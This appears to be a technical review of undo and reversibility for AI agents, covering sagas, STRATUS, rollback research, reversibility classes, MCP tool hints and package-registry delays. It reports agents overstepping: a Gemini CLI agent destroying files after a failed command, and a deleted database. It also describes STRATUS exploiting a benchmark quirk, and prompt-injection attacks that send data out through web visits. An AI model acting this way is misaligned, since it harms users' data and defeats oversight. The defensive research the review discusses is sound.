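Soft deletion can be very quick to reverse because the data never moved. The data can be restored only during a retention period, such as the 48 hours Railway allows for a deleted volume. Soft deletion doesn't protect against overwriting. If an agent replaces a report with an empty page and saves it, the trash folder contains nothing to restore because nothing was deleted. An agent with permission to empty the trash can also end the retention period early.

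A longer retention period gives people more time to undo a mistake, but it can conflict with a duty to erase personal data. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, points out that data cannot be deleted on request from a strictly unchangeable record.

### A saga with an email in it

Garcia-Molina and Salem introduced the saga in 1987 for processes that involve several organizations or take too long for one transaction. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) describes a saga as a sequence of smaller transactions, T₁ to Tₙ, that commit separately and have corresponding compensating transactions, C₁ to Cₙ. If Tⱼ fails, the system runs Cⱼ₋₁, then Cⱼ₋₂, and so on back to C₁.

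Suppose an agent arranges a trip in four steps:

| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve a hotel room | Cancel the reservation |
| 2 | Charge the customer $400 | Refund $400 |
| 3 | Email a confirmation to the customer | Email a correction |
| 4 | Reserve a seat on a train | Cancel the seat |

The train is full, so step 4 fails. The system emails a correction, refunds the $400 and cancels the room, in that order. The hotel may have turned away another guest while it held the room, and the customer may wait a few days for the refund.

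The email can't be undone. The correction is a second message that leaves the first one in the customer's inbox. If the customer read the confirmation and then bought a nonrefundable concert ticket for the same weekend, the correction won't get that money back. The customer might also miss the correction and turn up at the hotel.

Moving the email to the end would have prevented this, because the agent would not have confirmed anything until it had the train seat. But sagas were designed for steps that fail, and an agent's harmful actions often succeed. If the agent books the wrong weekend, all four steps succeed in either order, so nothing triggers the compensations, and nobody notices the error until they read the email.

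Compensations can fail too. A refund request may time out without confirming whether the money went back, and a second request could pay the customer twice. The engineering blog tianpan.co advises making every compensation safe to repeat. The payment service could do this by giving each refund a unique number and ignoring duplicates. The blog also advises recording the compensation before taking the action. If the system charged the card first and crashed before recording how to refund it, it would have no record of the refund it needed to make. When the refund is recorded first, the system may later try to refund a charge it never made, so the compensation has to allow for that.

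Long sagas need reliable compensations. If each of ten compensations works 99% of the time and the system doesn't retry, all ten work only about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904).

### SagaLLM

SagaLLM applies sagas to groups of AI agents that work on one plan. It keeps three kinds of records outside the language models: task information such as booking details, a log of each completed operation with its reasoning and compensation, and a graph of which operations depend on which others. If a flight booking fails, the system can use the graph to find and cancel the hotel and train bookings that depended on it, leaving unrelated bookings alone.

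The published tests covered four planning problems, and none involved a real booking. In one, a group of friends has to run errands and reach a wedding by 3 p.m., and at 1 p.m. a traffic alert triples travel times around the airport. DeepSeek R1's revised plan had a driver leaving for the airport shortly after 1 p.m., although the driver had already arrived there at 12:40. SagaLLM's log of completed actions is meant to prevent this kind of mistake.

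The evidence for SagaLLM is thin. According to the published account, only SagaLLM handled the traffic alert correctly, but OpenAI's o1 also produced a feasible plan. The summary uses words such as "Always" and "Rarely" instead of success rates to compare SagaLLM with ordinary models. The tests support keeping a record of past actions outside the model, but they don't show how often a real hotel or airline would accept a compensating action.

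### STRATUS and its undo agent

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, measured the value of undo more directly. STRATUS is a group of agents that repairs faults in cloud services, with separate agents for detecting a fault, diagnosing it, repairing it and undoing a failed repair. Before each attempt, the system records the current state and gives it a severity score:

severity = *w*₁ × (active alerts) + *w*₂ × (broken service commitments) + *w*₃ × (unhealthy machines)

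The weights *w* are positive numbers. The repair agent may then run up to 20 commands. If the severity afterward is no higher than before, the changes stay. Otherwise the undo agent reverses them. In one example, a faulty repair raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so the undo agent brings it back to 15. In another, the severity rises from 12 to 18 but ends at 9, and the repair stays because the system compares only the start and the end.

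For each change, STRATUS puts the affected component's previous state on a stack, and the undo agent restores these states from the top down. If a setting goes from 1 to 2 and then to 3, the stack contains 1 with 2 on top. Restoring 2 and then 1 returns the setting to its original value, but the opposite order would leave it at 2. Chen and colleagues describe the undo agent as "arguably not intelligent", since it just follows the stack. This helps recovery because the undo doesn't depend on the judgment that led to the failed repair.

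STRATUS blocks commands that it can't undo, or replaces them with ones it can. For example, when an agent tries to delete a file, the system moves the file to a backup volume instead.

Chen and colleagues tested three versions of STRATUS, all running GPT-4o, on 13 repair problems from a benchmark called AIOpsLab:

| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 (15.4%) | 73 seconds |
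| Retries without undoing the failed attempt | 3 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds |
| Undoes the failed attempt, then retries | 9 (69.2%) | 812 seconds |

Retrying without undo solved three of the 13 problems, one more than not retrying. Retrying from a clean state solved nine and took a third less time than retrying without undo. Chen and colleagues explain that failed repairs make the system worse and so harder to save. The sample is small, but the difference is large.

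STRATUS also solved nine of 18 problems in another benchmark, ITBench. That result is weaker because in eight problems it took advantage of a quirk in the test that made the fault disappear when the affected component was restarted. A restart would not fix a wrong setting or a broken disk.

The guarantee that STRATUS never leaves a system worse off holds only if changes can be undone exactly and only one agent makes changes at a time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult for data inside applications and for interactions with outside systems. The severity score also measures only the service's health, so a repair that deleted old customer records might trigger no alert, and STRATUS would then keep it.

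Models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, would probably solve more of these problems. Even so, the best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100 on *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark in which faults overlap while the service keeps running. This score isn't comparable with STRATUS's success rate. Agents often found the fault but rarely repaired it in time as the load increased, which suggests that diagnosis is no longer the main obstacle.

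### The agent's memory and the outside world

As an agent works, it adds to its context, which is the text of the task and everything the agent has done and seen. It also changes files, databases and other people's inboxes. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) notes that the system can always restore the context to an earlier point by deleting the text added since then. The outside world can be only partly restored. An agent can delete a file it has just created, but it can only follow a sent email with a correction, and canceling a ticket may cost a fee.

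Restoring only the agent's memory can cause new harm. Suppose an agent pays an invoice, something then fails, and the operator restores the agent to a point before the payment. The agent has no record of paying and may pay again. Ding and colleagues call the recovery step an attack surface because an attacker who can force a restart may be able to make the agent repeat a payment or use a one-time permission twice. The remedy is to record outside effects in a log that the restoration doesn't change. When the agent tries to pay the invoice again, the system returns the saved receipt instead of sending a new payment.

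The opposite mismatch occurs if a rollback restores the files but not the agent's memory. The agent may then rely on work that no longer exists. An agent's memory can also be wrong from the start. Vanlightly describes a user who asked Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked and destroyed the files one by one as it tried to move them there. When the user asked it to reverse the move, it looked for the files in the nonexistent folder. Vanlightly would not want an agent in that condition to attempt a repair.

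Restoring the environment and the agent's context together avoids a mismatch between them, but it also erases what the agent learned from its mistake, so the agent may repeat it. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, tested a method that restores both but keeps separate notes about the failed attempt. The notes may contain a general lesson, such as that a door needs a key. They leave out claims about the current state, such as that the agent is holding the key, because the rollback may have made those false. The method raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points on three benchmarks, all of which let the system save and restore the environment at will.

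Zhai and colleagues studied how far back an agent should roll back when a user changes a request halfway through. Their method finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new request, reverses or compensates for everything from that point on, and continues from there. In 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, it did about as well as starting over, with 14.6 times fewer wasted steps. The tools were simulated, so the test doesn't show how often a real cancellation or refund would go through.

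### How rare rollback is in agent research

Ding and colleagues sorted 435 works on agents with lasting memory, or on closely related topics, by what each one covered. Of these, 269 covered retrieving information and 200 covered storing it, but only 27 (6%) offered any form of rollback. No work from before 2025 offered it, and only 9.5% of those from 2026 did.

The figure of 27 is an estimate. A second person independently sorted more than half the works, and the two sorters agreed on only 11 of the 19 that either had marked as offering rollback. The total also combines three abilities that differ greatly in difficulty: restoring a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task, and reversing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues say that reversing outside effects is rarer than the total suggests.

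The survey covers research papers, so it doesn't show how many agents in use today have backups, as PocketOS's agent did. It also found no work that reported how often recovery succeeded, or what it cost, after an agent's stored information was corrupted.

### Experiments with later edits

Waghmare and Sufi's paper mainly classifies agent actions, but it also includes some of the few controlled tests of undo. They tested what happens when someone else has worked on the same thing before the undo begins.

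The text-file experiment used four test files, four scenarios and three ways of undoing an agent's edit, for 48 observations. The simplest method replaces the whole file with a copy from before the edit. A more cautious method does this only if nobody has changed the file since the edit. The third is a three-way merge, which uses the file as it was before the agent's edit, as it was just after, and as it is now. Comparing the first two versions shows what the agent changed, and comparing the last two shows what somebody else changed later. The merge removes the agent's changes and keeps the later ones, unless the two overlap.

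| What happened after the agent's edit | Whole-file copy | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Restored, 4 of 4 | Restored, 4 of 4 | Restored, 4 of 4 |
| Someone edited another paragraph | Later work erased, 4 of 4 | Left for a person, 4 of 4 | Agent's edit removed and later work kept, 4 of 4 |
| Someone edited the same line | Later work erased, 4 of 4 | Left for a person, 4 of 4 | Left for a person, 4 of 4 |

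In the fourth scenario the system couldn't save a copy beforehand, so it withheld the agent's edit in every case.

Waghmare and Sufi also ran 16 scenarios with six existing tools for Git and SQLite, using two sets of test data for each scenario. All 32 results were the same when they repeated the experiment. In Git, a commit is a saved version of a project, and the documented way to undo one is to move back by one commit while leaving the files alone. This worked for an ordinary commit, but if a colleague had made another commit in the meantime, it took the colleague's commit out of the branch and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file was still on disk. A simple check prevented this by leaving the decision to a person when the agent's commit was no longer the latest.

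The same undo also failed if the agent had committed during a merge. The files and the branch returned to their earlier state, but Git lost the markers showing that a merge was in progress. Checking only the files would not have revealed the problem.

In SQLite, the agent created a table and the undo command dropped it. This restored the database exactly unless the table numbered its rows automatically, in which case SQLite kept an empty internal table for the numbering. The leftover table is probably harmless, but it means that dropping a table does not always fully undo creating it.

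The more serious failure was that the undo could delete later work without leaving a trace. If someone had added a row to the new table before the undo, dropping the table deleted that row too. The database then matched its original state, so a test that compared only the beginning and the end would have counted the undo as a success. Waghmare and Sufi therefore argue that a recovery test should check both that the mistake is gone and that later work is still there.

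Undoing a changed value was safer. ROLLBACK had no effect after the commit, so the undo relied on a copy of the old value saved in advance. A command restored that value only if the row hadn't changed since the agent's update. This worked when nobody else had edited the table and when someone had edited a different row. If someone had edited the same row, the command left the newer value in place.

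In the browser experiments, Waghmare and Sufi tested whether unsaved text would return after a tab closed. They ran 46 cases each in Chromium and Firefox and 20 in Safari, all twice. Reopening the closed tab restored text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a rich editor, which allows formatting, did not return in any of the three. If the page had saved every change to the browser's local storage, the full text came back in all three, even when the user opened the page afresh. If the page had saved only the first edit, usually only that edit came back.

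The results show that closing a tab may or may not be reversible, depending on how the page stores text, so an agent can't tell from the command's name whether the action can be undone. Because the three browsers ran under different conditions, the results don't show that Safari is worse.

All these experiments are small and deliberately simple. A four-out-of-four result shows what a method does in a given situation, but not how often colleagues edit the same line. The later edits were also finished before the undo began, so the tests don't cover the harder case of someone typing while the undo runs.

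### Why undo gets harder with time

In the experiments, every method worked on an ordinary text file as long as nobody else had changed it. Changes by others caused problems, and such changes become more likely the longer a mistake goes unnoticed.

A simple model shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose people make *r* edits an hour to some shared data, at random times, and a fraction *q* of those edits overlap with the agent's change. After *t* hours, the expected number of overlapping edits is *r* × *q* × *t*, and the chance that there are none is:

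e^(−*r* × *q* × *t*)

With 20 edits an hour, 2% of which overlap, the results are:

| Time before the undo begins | Later edits that a snapshot would erase | Expected conflicts for a person to settle | Chance that a merge finishes without a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3 | 0.07 | 94% |
| 1 hour | 20 | 0.4 | 67% |
| 3 hours | 60 | 1.2 | 30% |
| 8 hours | 160 | 3.2 | 4% |

An operator who notices the harm within ten minutes can probably merge the changes automatically. After eight hours, somebody will almost certainly have to resolve conflicts by hand, and more edits may arrive while they do it. Slow detection therefore makes restoration take longer as well as start later.

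The model probably understates the problem, because a merge finds only edits to the same place. If an agent enters a wrong price and a salesperson uses it in a quote, the quote is in a different document, so the merge finds no overlap. Undoing the agent's edit corrects the price list but leaves the quote wrong. Ding and colleagues describe the same weakness in agents' own memories, where correcting a fact rarely leads the system to check summaries or commitments based on the old version. The customer may also have already accepted the quote and ordered materials, which no merge or backup can reverse.

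Undoing a mistake gets harder as people do more work that relies on it, and this happens faster when the data is used often. An archived file that nobody opens is as easy to restore on day 29 of a 30-day retention period as on day 1, but may be impossible to restore on day 31. In a live booking system, a customer may act on a wrong entry within a minute. An operator who finds the mistake late has more of this later work to preserve, more people to contact and fewer old copies to restore from.

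## Sorting agent actions by whether they can be undone

An agent can ask for approval before an action that would be hard to undo. Software can enforce this with a gate, a check that an action must pass before it takes effect, but the gate needs information about how reversible each action is. People can supply this for every tool in advance, or software can search for later actions that would reverse the effect.

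Researchers were classifying actions by whether they can be undone before today's agents existed. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) explains that in classical AI planning, an action counts as reversible if some sequence of later actions restores the earlier state. Starting in 2017, researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, trained agents to avoid states they couldn't reliably leave. Others penalized agents for making states unreachable. An agent can't safely learn by trial and error which of a company's deletions are permanent, so the newer methods start from descriptions of the agent's tools.

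### Five classes

Waghmare and Sufi designed their recovery experiments to test a classification with five levels:

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Reading a file | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the exact earlier state | Saving a commit in Git | Act, then notify the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited cost | Creating a database table, which the agent can drop again | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance |
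| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing who has access to a system | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can take back or offset the effect | Sending a message to an outsider | Act only if a person authorizes it |

The software looks up a tool's class and then checks the arguments of the call, without using a language model. For example, a file-editing tool may have a preview option that changes nothing, so a rule can lower calls that use it to R0. If a call has several effects, the highest class applies, and an unrecognized call gets R4.

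R1 requires three conditions:

1. A version history, or a copy made before the action, contains the full earlier state.
2. The agent already has the authority to write that state back without anyone's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

PocketOS's deleted database failed the second condition because usable backups existed but only Railway's staff could restore them. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes a failure of the third condition, which it calls phantom compensation. In its example, an agent withdraws an offer after a supplier has acted on it. The withdrawal doesn't reverse what the supplier did, so the only protection is to control who sees the offer before it is final.

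The third condition is also hard to apply consistently. Waghmare and Sufi classify a message meant for outsiders as R4, even if the sender can delete it afterward. But they ignore incidental notifications, such as the automatic email a project's followers get when a file changes. A reviewer who counted those notifications would put many more actions in R4.

### One command, several classes

The class depends on the circumstances as well as the command. Under Waghmare and Sufi's definitions, overwriting a file could belong to any class except R0:

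| Situation | Class |
|---|---|
| The agent saved a copy first, and nobody else has seen the new version | R1 |
| The agent can rebuild an acceptable version from other data at a known cost | R2 |
| Only the IT department can restore the file from a backup | R3 |
| No copy exists and nobody can rebuild it | R4 |
| The file is a public price list that customers have already read | R4, even with a copy |

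A general label for a tool can't cover every situation. Committing in Git is labeled R1, but the usual way to undo a commit failed in the experiments when the agent had committed during a merge. Closing a browser tab is labeled R3, although the text in the tab came back in some tests. At Railway, the same deletion could be undone from the dashboard but not through the API.

Operators can lower a tool's class for their own system if they record a reason, except when the action discloses information. If the reason is that the system saves a copy first, the system must confirm the copy before each call. Otherwise, the original class applies. The classifier doesn't make the copy or check that it is complete.

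### How reliable the labels are

Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help label 536 tools from 20 servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. They labelled 333 tools R0, 31 R1, 18 R2, 39 R3 and 115 R4. The R4 tools make up 21% of all the tools but 57% of those that change something. These are percentages of tools rather than actions, so they don't show how often agents do something irreversible. Unless a rule makes an exception, a tool's label reflects its broadest effect, so a database tool that can delete records has the same label when it corrects a spelling mistake.

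All the labels are still drafts. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148:

| Registry label | Tools rated | Same class | Higher class | Lower class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 | 6 | – |
| R1 | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 | – | 4 |
| Total | 148 | 75 | 67 | 6 |

The match rate of 51% (75 of 148) understates agreement across the whole registry, because the sample contained every R1 and R2 tool but only a tenth of the R0 tools. Weighting each class by its share of the registry raises the match rate to about 74%.

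The R1 row is more worrying. R1 tools change something, but an agent may use them without asking. Sufi kept only one of the 31 tools in that class, and the other 30 would need approval under Sufi's ratings. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about whether outsiders would see a change and who could reverse it.

Sufi's ratings can't be assumed correct either. Sufi is a coauthor and, for 139 of the 148 tools, approved an AI's proposed ratings in batches. At least one proposal was wrong. The AI suggested R0 for a browser search tool that can also write its results to a file. The classifier passed all 738 checks of its rules, but the expected answers came from the same rules, so passing shows only that the software follows them.

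### Existing tool annotations

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that already has a way to describe risk. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind the standard, lists four optional hints that a developer can attach to a tool:

- whether it only reads
- whether its changes can be destructive
- whether repeating a call with the same arguments is safe
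- whether it reaches outside systems

If the four hints are missing, an application should assume the least safe value for each. It should also distrust hints from an unknown server, since a tool marked read-only could still delete files.

Waghmare and Sufi used these hints to class read-only tools as R0, other tools that reach outside systems as R4, the remaining destructive tools as R3, and all others as R1. No combination of hints produces R2, because none of them indicates whether a later action could compensate for the original one.

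The converted hints could be compared with the registry for 481 tools. They matched for 363 and differed for 118, or about a quarter. But 280 of the matches were R0 tools, which change nothing and are relatively easy to classify. Among the 178 tools that change something according to the registry, the hints matched for 83, or 47%.

For 61 tools, using the hints instead of the labels would change whether the agent asks for approval, adding requests for 41 and removing them for 20. Ten of those 20 had a read-only hint but an R4 label. Because the labels are drafts, these mismatches don't show whether the hint or the label was wrong in each case.

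Many developers leave the hints out. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, found that 58.8% of 2,766 tools from randomly chosen servers had none, compared with 41.5% of tools from a hand-picked set of well-known servers. Studies of popular tools therefore probably overstate how common the hints are.

In July 2026 Trofimov and Novikov checked 98,291 tools on servers they could reach over the internet. About a third had no destructive hint, and just over half had one that didn't apply because the tool was also marked read-only. The hint applied for 12.9% of tools, and 3.1% were marked as destructive.

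Even a correct hint often has no effect. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, read the code of 41 open-source applications and toolkits that connect agents to tools. In 39 of them, marking a tool as destructive did not change how the program handled an ordinary call. The Model Context Protocol project had written in March that prompting for confirmation was the most common use of hints. Both claims can be true if few programs use hints, or if those that do are mostly closed-source.

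### Four action types in "Revisable by Design"

Zhai and colleagues use four types of action in their study of how agents should respond when a user changes a request:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Idempotent | Reading a file |
| Reversible | Creating a file, which the agent can delete |
| Compensable | Sending an email, which the agent can follow with a correction |
| Irreversible | Making a payment that has settled |

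They have no equivalent of R3, so a file that only an administrator can restore doesn't clearly fit any of their categories. They also treat a sent email as compensable, while Waghmare and Sufi would put it in R4 if it went to an outsider. An agent could send such emails within an approved budget under their scheme, but would need explicit authorization under Waghmare and Sufi's.

The name "idempotent" is misleading here. It normally means that repeating an action has no further effect, which is also true of deleting a file. Trofimov and Novikov use deletion to argue that no single scale of reversibility contains all the information software needs. After a request times out, for example, the agent has to determine whether repeating it is safe, which it can't do from a class such as R4.

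Zhai and colleagues summarize a task by its reversibility ratio, the share of available tools that are idempotent or reversible. If 12 of an agent's 16 tools qualify, the ratio is 0.75. They argue that a better planner can't make up for a low ratio, because no plan can unsend an email or take back a settled payment. This follows from their definitions. But the ratio doesn't account for how often the agent uses each tool. An agent with one email tool and nine reading tools has a ratio of 0.9 whether it sends one email or a thousand.

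Their experiments give the ratio only partial support. A separate copy of the AI model that ran the agents scored their work from 1 to 5. Zhai and colleagues then compared their method, which reverses only the conflicting work, with an agent that knew about the changed request from the start:

| Reversibility ratio | Their method | Agent that knew in advance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 3.70 | 3.89 | 0.19 |
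| 0.75 | 3.06 | 3.83 | 0.77 |
| 0.50 | 2.84 | 3.52 | 0.68 |
| 0.25 | 2.92 | 3.36 | 0.44 |

The gap was smallest when the agent could undo everything exactly, but it didn't keep growing as the ratio fell. The simulated tools came with correct labels, so the experiment didn't test the hardest part, deciding what type a real action is.

### POLAR's reversibility score

POLAR computes a score between 0 and 1 before an agent acts. It uses an ontology, here a hand-written description of how each tool changes a company's records and which actions could reverse the change. The software searches this description for steps that would undo the action and scores each one. In the table, *w* is the author's confidence in the entry and *loss* is the share of value that the reversal fails to recover, such as a fee.

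| How the step can be reversed | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Another tool reverses it exactly | Two tools with opposite effects on one record | *w* |
| The same tool reverses it under some condition | Changing the baggage on a reservation | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another action partly compensates | Changing a flight and paying the price difference | *w* × (1 − *loss*) |
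| It can't, because the step uses up something irreplaceable | Redeeming a single-use certificate | 0 |
| It can't, because the effect is outside the system | Emailing a certificate | 0 |

The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step:

score = min(score of step 1, ..., score of step *n*)

In the main experiments, POLAR blocked any change that scored below 0.80 or could not be undone. If *w* is 0.95, a step with a loss of 0.10 scores 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 and passes, while one with a loss of 0.20 scores 0.76 and fails. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. This is sensible in that one irreversible step blocks the sequence, but it ignores the total of many small losses. Ten steps that each score 0.81 would pass even if the customer had to pay ten fees.

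Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service tasks with six models, most of them small. They attempted 150 runs for each combination of model and industry. The reward is the average task score, from 0 to 1.

| Industry | Models that improved | Change in average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4 of 6 | −0.12 to +0.18 |
| Retail | 1 of 6 | −0.24 to +0.03 |
| Telecom | 3 of 6 | −0.06 to +0.05 |

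POLAR raised the reward in eight of the 18 combinations. On the airline tasks, it raised the reward for the four weaker models and lowered it for the two strongest. On the retail tasks, it often blocked returns and exchanges, which are hard to reverse but are also what customers ask for.

Even the airline gains may have little to do with reversibility. The airline ontology contained no exact inverses, so when Kang and colleagues allowed only exact inverses, POLAR rejected nearly every change. One model's reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full method in the same tests. Weaker models may make so many wrong changes that blocking almost every change helps.

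The reward also doesn't measure prevented harm. POLAR blocked 1,745 decisions across the experiments, but nobody labelled them as harmful or harmless. POLAR didn't carry out the reversals it found, so the score's accuracy depends on the description it was based on. If someone forgets to record that a tool also sends an email, POLAR could approve an irreversible action.

### Replaying recorded attacks

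Waghmare and Sufi tested their gate on recordings of 2,158 agent runs from two existing benchmarks, all using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In 949 runs, the material the agent read contained an attacker's hidden instructions, a technique called prompt injection. The other 1,209 were benign. They counted how often each gate would have required approval.

The gate also took earlier actions into account. Model Context Protocol points out that the risk of a tool for searching emails depends on the agent's other tools. Once an agent had read any data, the gate therefore raised the rating to R4 for every action that could send data out, unless the destination was on an approved list. This included opening a web page, since the address an agent requests can contain stolen information.

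The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and Waghmare and Sufi could link 29 of these to a particular action.

| Gate | Attack actions caught, of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 benign runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before any action that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility classes, with web visits as a way to send data | 29 | 1,904 |
| Reversibility classes, with web visits as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

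All 11 extra catches depend on the gate treating web visits as risky. If it treated them as ordinary reading, it would catch 18 attacks, the same as the simple rule about writing. The 11 also all come from one group of tasks, which simulated the workplace chat service Slack. Treating web visits as risky is reasonable, but it doesn't require reversibility classes. A rule requiring confirmation before every write and web visit would probably have caught all 29 attacks too.

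Overall, the classes led to only nine more requests than the rule about writing, an increase of 0.5%. In the benign Slack runs, requests rose from 34 to 47, or 38%. They fell by four in a group of office tasks and didn't change in the other five groups. The classes are meant to let an agent make easily reversed changes without asking, but in these recordings they almost never reduced the number of requests.

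The replay couldn't test the gate on the 18 successful attacks that had no clearly linked action. It also doesn't show how users would have responded when asked, and the gate wouldn't have protected a user who approved the attacker's request.

### Reversibility and severity

A reversible action can do more harm than an irreversible one. npm restored left-pad in full, but only after its removal had disrupted thousands of projects. An agent that charges a customer $40,000 by mistake can refund the money, which might put the action in R2, but the customer may miss a rent payment in the meantime. A thank-you note to a customer is in R4 because nobody can unsend it, but it will almost never hurt anyone.

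A gate based only on reversibility would interrupt people for thank-you notes and might let the $40,000 charge through if it fell within an approved budget. In the replay, a gate based only on severity caught nine of the 29 attacks, though it made 43% fewer requests than the rule about writing. Waghmare and Sufi say that their classes should not replace a judgment of severity or limits on what an agent may do.

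Their own scale partly mixes severity with reversibility. R3 includes changes to access and changes that make a service unavailable, even if the agent could reverse them in seconds. Asking before such changes may be wise because they can do a lot of damage quickly, but that reason concerns severity. An operator who sees only the label R3 can't tell whether the action is hard to undo or only dangerous while it lasts.

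## Delays and approvals before an action takes effect

A gate can let an action through after a set time or when somebody approves it. In 2026 package registries and the tools around them introduced gates of both kinds. Previously, most new releases became available at once, and registries removed the malicious ones after somebody reported them. Five changes arrived between May and July:

| Change | What it holds back | For how long | Who can release it | What it misses |
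|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged publishing (npm, May) | New versions, if the maintainer has turned it on | Until someone approves or rejects them | A maintainer | Malicious code that a maintainer approves |
| Account freeze (npm, June) | Publishing from an important account after a sensitive change | 72 hours | Nobody has to, since it ends automatically | Attacks that don't involve such a change |
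| Scan before release (npm, July) | New packages | Usually about five minutes | The scanner, or npm's staff after a review | Malware that the scanner doesn't recognize |
| Default cooldown (Dependabot, July) | Proposed upgrades to new versions | Three days | The project's owner, by changing a setting | Slow-acting malware and installs by other routes |
| Limit on old releases (PyPI, July) | New files for a release more than 14 days old | Permanently | Nobody, so the maintainer must publish a new version | Malicious new releases |

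### Staged publishing

Staged publishing separates uploading a new version of a package from releasing it. According to npm, a developer or an automated build system sends the version to a queue, where maintainers can inspect it. Nobody else can install it until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. Uploading to the queue doesn't require this extra proof, so a build system can do it unattended. An attacker with stolen build credentials, like the one who attacked LiteLLM on PyPI, could add a malicious version to the queue but couldn't release it.

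GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* recommends combining the queue with trusted publishing, in which npm accepts uploads from a particular build workflow without a stored password. Maintainers can limit that workflow to staging. According to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm*, since September a workflow can publish directly only if the maintainer has allowed it, and nobody can approve a staged version until npm has scanned it for malware.

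Trusted publishing without an approval step has already failed. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, reported a flaw that let anyone who claimed an abandoned GitHub repository name publish to the affected packages. GitHub says it has shipped fixes. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, described a compromised package with valid provenance, a signed record of where a package was built. Checking provenance did not distinguish the attacker from the owner, but a maintainer might have questioned an unexpected approval request.

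Approval requires a maintainer to be present but doesn't require them to read the code. npm is introducing batch approval, which lets a maintainer release up to 100 packages with one confirmation and one two-factor check. This helps projects that release many packages together, but few people will inspect 100 packages before approving them. Staged publishing is also optional, and InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* describes its adoption as uneven.

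### The 72-hour account freeze

npm freezes an account that controls any of its most widely used packages when someone changes the account's email address or uses a recovery code to get past two-factor authentication. According to GitHub's *npm adds preventive account protection for high-impact accounts*, the account then can't publish, manage access tokens or change team membership for 72 hours. npm sends an alert to the previous email address. After 72 hours the account works normally again, without anyone confirming the change.

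The freeze would probably have delayed the axios attack, because the email address on the hijacked account had changed. It does not delay an attacker who steals a publishing token and leaves the account settings unchanged.

The freeze also works only if the maintainer sees the alert in time. A Hacker News commenter quoted by InfoQ called three days "absurd" because maintainers travel and fall ill, and thought 30 days more realistic. Suppose a maintainer ignores email during a two-week vacation, and an attacker changes the address at a random time during it. If the change comes in the first 11 days, the three-day freeze ends before the maintainer returns, so the attacker has a 79% chance of outlasting it (11 ÷ 14). A 14-day freeze would last until the maintainer was back, but it would also stop honest maintainers from publishing for two weeks after they changed their address. Another commenter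 suggested measuring how long maintainers take to respond to a compromise and making the freeze slightly longer than most of them need.

A third commenter had paid eight dollars for the expired email domain of a package's only author. Whoever controls the domain also receives npm's alert, so a longer freeze wouldn't help.

### Scanning before release

npm now scans new packages before anyone can install them. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* says this typically takes about five minutes but can take 15 or more. npm then publishes the package, holds it for manual review or blocks it, and a publisher may be able to appeal. Publishers can't unpublish a version during the scan, so those who notice a mistake in those minutes have to wait until the version is public.

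In *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?*, OpenSourceMalware welcomes scanning before publication but expects it to repeat the old scanner's errors. GitHub said in April that it already scanned every version, yet large outbreaks still happened, so OpenSourceMalware thinks npm has only moved the same scanner to an earlier point. This is plausible but unconfirmed, because GitHub's announcement doesn't name the scanner or include how much malware it catches.

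Running the same scanner before release instead of after could still help a lot. Socket's scan flagged the malicious axios versions within minutes. If npm had held those versions until a similar scan finished, nobody would have installed them.

OpenSourceMalware also sees a contradiction between the five-minute scan and GitHub's statement in April that a person confirms each detection. The two are compatible if harmless packages pass in five minutes and suspicious ones wait longer for a reviewer. But GitHub doesn't say whether a person confirms every block, and automatic blocking would stop some honest publishers. Holding a new version does less damage than removing one already in use, because no one's software depends on the new version yet. npm can therefore justify holding a version on weaker evidence than it would need to remove one.

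To reduce false alarms, GitHub requires publishers of security tools that resemble malware to declare them and explain their legitimate use. Publishers can't withdraw the declaration in later versions. OpenSourceMalware objects that attackers will never declare anything, so only honest publishers will do the paperwork. But the declaration is meant to give reviewers more information about honest packages, and it doesn't guarantee approval.

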